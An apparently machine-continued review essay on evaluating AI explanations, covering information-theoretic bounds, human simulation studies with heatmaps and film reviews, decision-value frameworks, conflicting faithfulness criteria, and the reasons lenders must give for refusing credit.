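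*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce a person's expected loss if they used it optimally. Under log loss, this value is the mutual information, so a guarantee in bits guarantees value to someone whose job is to state accurate probabilities. But most overseers have to approve or reject something, and they may also misread a signal or give it the wrong weight.

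### What people do with explanations

Chen and colleagues also tested L2X on people. They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job market, the ten words L2X picked from each of 500 film reviews, and asked whether the review was favourable. The workers' averaged answers matched the classifier's for 84.4 percent of the reviews, slightly above the 83.3 percent reported for people who read whole reviews. In a second test, with a different classifier, workers saw one selected sentence, and their answers matched the classifier's 77.4 percent of the time. These figures apparently exclude reviews that came out as neutral, including some where the selected words conveyed nothing.

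The workers had not trained alongside L2X and could not have learned a code from it, so their answers are better evidence than the accuracy of L2X's own predictor. But the test shows only that the highlighted words convey the reviewer's opinion, and the classifier may have relied on other words. The scheme that Hsia and colleagues used against EVAL-X, which highlights words typical of the classifier's prediction, would probably also pass this test.

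Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X with two radiologists and 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the regions selected by four methods, in random order, and ranked them by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, close to the best possible. BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser but trains its selector and predictor together, came second with 2.29, followed by INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X suggests that REAL-X ranked better because its predictor was trained separately.

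REAL-X also scored highest on EVAL-X, but the other three methods all scored between 51.7 and 54.0 percent, with L2X at the top. On 300 test images, differences that small could easily be chance. The radiologists had clear preferences among these three methods' explanations, even though all three scored almost equally poorly with the independent predictor. But the radiologists were judging what a doctor would need for a diagnosis, and nobody asked them to predict the classifier's output.

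Asking people to predict a model's output is a more direct test of whether they understand the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do with an altered input. An explanation that merely gives away the output can do well in forward simulation, but it helps less in counterfactual simulation, where the output may change.

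Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran an unusually well-controlled forward simulation with 200 people. Participants saw a jagged curve, with a heatmap over the part that had supposedly decided an AI's classification. A peak in that part meant class A and a valley meant class B, but participants had to work this out. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the correct explanation. They shifted the heatmap so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the right region. Each participant had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

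| Heatmap correct | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between the first two rows may be chance, but people whose heatmaps were 70 percent correct did little better than guessing, and none got more than 75 percent right. Heatmap correctness clearly mattered but was far from enough, since many participants with perfect heatmaps stayed near 50 percent while others did very well. The curve and the heatmap together contained nearly the full bit of information about each decision, but guesses that are right 69 percent of the time carry only about 0.11 bits if the errors fall equally on both classes.

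Some participants predicted well but named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. User satisfaction would therefore be least useful to an overseer when the explanations are wrong.

Most of the earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review used photographs, where people can often recognise the object without help. In one, plainly wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, people learned to predict a model's outputs from several kinds of heatmap, and how well they did had no clear link with the heatmaps' correctness scores. On some datasets, people predicted worse with the more correct heatmaps.

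The evidence on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors is also discouraging. Several studies found that explanations made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, though a few found that explanations reduced blind reliance.

### Conditioning on what the user knows

One response is to put the reader into the formula. In 2020, Alexander Jung and Pedro Nardelli proposed choosing the explanation that tells a user most about the model's output beyond what that user already knows. If E is the explanation and U the user's knowledge, the quantity to maximise is

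I(E; Y | U).

The exclusive-or example shows how much the value of information can depend on what someone already knows. Learning the second coin toss gives no information about the result to someone who knows neither toss, but a full bit to someone who knows the first. With duplicates, the second copy gives a full bit to someone who knows neither and nothing to someone who knows the first.

Jung and Nardelli's method explains a model as a whole. Karner's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI* (2026), combines it with L2X so that the explanation can vary with the input as well as the user. In tests with no human participants, exact solutions were informative for a wide range of simulated users with different levels of knowledge. But exact solutions are impractical, and Karner found it mathematically impossible to build a practical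 version that is free of encoding.

Conditioning on what users know, U, does not solve the secret table problem either, because I(g(E); Y | U) still equals I(E; Y | U). The formula still assumes that users can extract everything an explanation contains.

### Treating people as the predictor

Usable information, the part that a given family of predictors can extract, doesn't depend on that assumption. If the predictors are people who don't have the table, scrambling an explanation reduces its usable information to almost nothing. Forward simulation comes close to measuring this quantity. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability, meaning how well someone can predict a model from its explanations, as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model judge.

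Guarantees of this kind are possible but require many participants. Hoeffding's inequality applies to people as it does to test images, provided that the participants are a random sample of the intended users. For the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 17 percentage points, so their average accuracy of 69 percent guarantees only that the intended users would average at least 52 percent. A margin of 5 points would take about 600 people for one kind of explanation and one task. Assumptions about how accuracy varies between people would give a tighter estimate.

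Researchers often save money by using a model in place of a human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a stand-in with the same architecture as the model under study, citing an earlier finding that scores from such stand-ins correlate with human judgments of usefulness. But the stand-in learns from inputs paired with their explanations, so it could pick up a code that no person would recognise.

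### What an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. They first show that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. This result resembles the data processing inequality. It implies that such an explanation can help a doctor only if the doctor can't make full use of the scan and the prediction without it.

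The proof assumes that the explanation is a fixed function of the input and the prediction. That is reasonable when the unknown is something about the patient. But an auditor may want to know about the model, and two models can compute the same prediction in different ways. An explanation computed from a model's internals can distinguish them, so even an ideal auditor may learn something from it.

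Guo, Ustun and Hullman then measure three gains. The first is how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with all the available features than by knowing only how common each outcome is. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided. The third is how much people's decisions improve when they receive the explanation. If either of the first two is close to zero, the third is unlikely to be large.

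They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and without help they captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Heatmaps made with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, examples of similar reviews by 8, and random highlights by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on whether the heatmaps were faithful. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were favourable. The explanations contained almost no information that people hadn't already used, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

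In a third test, a language model playing the human auditor had to decide whether a network's training data had included toxic comments, given the network's most important sparse-autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all of the useful information. The simulated auditor's accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so it missed most of the gain available to an ideal auditor.

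In a related paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues designed explanations around what people miss. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They labelled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales, so the AI could use them but people couldn't. The AI's estimate alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a table of SHAP values left the reduction about the same, at 5.88. When the table also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked, the reduction was 6.94.

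The same highlights gave a reduction of only 5.31 with another AI that was about equally accurate but used only the four features people could read. This fits the theory, though the researchers had built the missing information into the task. Their analysis of an existing deepfake experiment is closer to real use. The AI's predictions carried about 65 percent of the value available to an ideal decision-maker, and people's own judgments carried about 15 percent. People who could see the AI's predictions reached only about 30 percent.

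The drawback of this approach is that someone has to say what a good decision is worth. In the auditing example, changing one penalty from 20 points to 5 reversed the ranking of the two tests. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking the worst case over many possible payoffs when the right one is unclear. That is more cautious, but it may not be able to rank explanations that are good for different things.

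### Three criteria, three winners

Someone who ignores decisions and wants only the most faithful explanation has to make a similar choice. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features that gives the input they explain a score of 20. Removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, and removing the others one at a time lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations that each give every feature a weight. The table lists the two features with the largest weights for each explanation.

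| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared error when someone uses the weights to predict the effect of a change, here the removal of a single feature. The first explanation has the right weights, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is poor. Features 2 and 3 do best on their own, with a score of 7, while removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most. Each criterion therefore ranks a different explanation first.

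Shanklin and colleagues trace this to what an explanation claims, not to measurement error, since the model is completely known. The explanation "features 1 and 2" could mean that the score depends on those features, or that they are enough to produce it. A criterion has to specify which altered inputs to try, which results count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and argue that the choices must be justified by the explanation's form, its purpose, and the rules on what it must disclose. A bound on mutual information also reflects such choices, because it averages over inputs and concerns what an observer could infer.

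### Reasons for refusing a loan

Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Congress introduced the duty to give the principal reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must describe factors "actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

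This requirement rules out some explanations that score perfectly in bits. If two columns always vary together and the model reads only one, both carry the same information about its refusals, but only the one it reads meets the requirement.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. They group related columns into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. They switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and average each factor's effect on the risk score. This average is a version of the Shapley value. The factors with the largest averages go into the notice.

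The result depends on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method using a strong applicant as the reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify. One method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

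It is harder to decide how to credit factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 evenly, assigning 2 points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

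Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either factor. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a formula that serves both aims. A guarantee in bits wouldn't provide one either, because all four factors affected the score and the dispute is over which two to mention.

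### The case for a bound anyway

A defender of formal bounds can accept most of this and reply that the bound was never meant to measure understanding. People can be satisfied with a false explanation, and random highlights can help them almost as much as real ones. An auditor needs a check that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Error rates provide one, since a second auditor can remeasure them on new data, with 10,000 cases if necessary, without recruiting anyone. Some evidence also suggests that the game behind the Merlin-Arthur bound resists manipulation. In Wäldchen and colleagues' census experiment, a Merlin with an incentive to hide the use of "sex" went back to showing it once Arthur had to withstand Morgana.

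This is a good argument for having some formal test, but a weaker one for the existing bounds. The Merlin-Arthur bound withstands manipulation only if κ and α are favourable, and nobody has measured them on realistic data. A company that may choose its own criterion can pick one that its explanations happen to pass. Shanklin and colleagues note a related worry in the legal literature, that providers can exploit ambiguity to select explanations that are hard to contest. A regulator would have to fix the criterion in advance and defend it for that setting.

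A reader can't get more information from an explanation than it contains, so an upper limit on that information also limits how well anyone can use the explanation to predict the output. If an explanation carries 0.3 bits about a choice between two equally common outputs, nobody who sees only the explanation can predict the output correctly more than about 81 percent of the time. The variational bound and the Merlin-Arthur theorem, however, both give lower limits. A certified 0.9 bits means that some reader could predict the output well, but not necessarily that a loan officer could.

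So a bound is useful when a classifier receives only the selected features and an auditor wants to know whether those features are informative in themselves or merely part of a code. It can also help a developer decide whether to test an explanation method with people, which costs far more than running it on test data. Because it is an average, it is much less useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust one particular answer. It is also much less useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to correct. It may not help someone looking for a rare but serious fault, as with the report that omitted sex.

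For tasks like these, developers have to test the explanation on the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend starting with a small trial in which people get no explanation. The trial shows which useful information people already take into account, and the developer can then choose an explanation that supplies what they miss.
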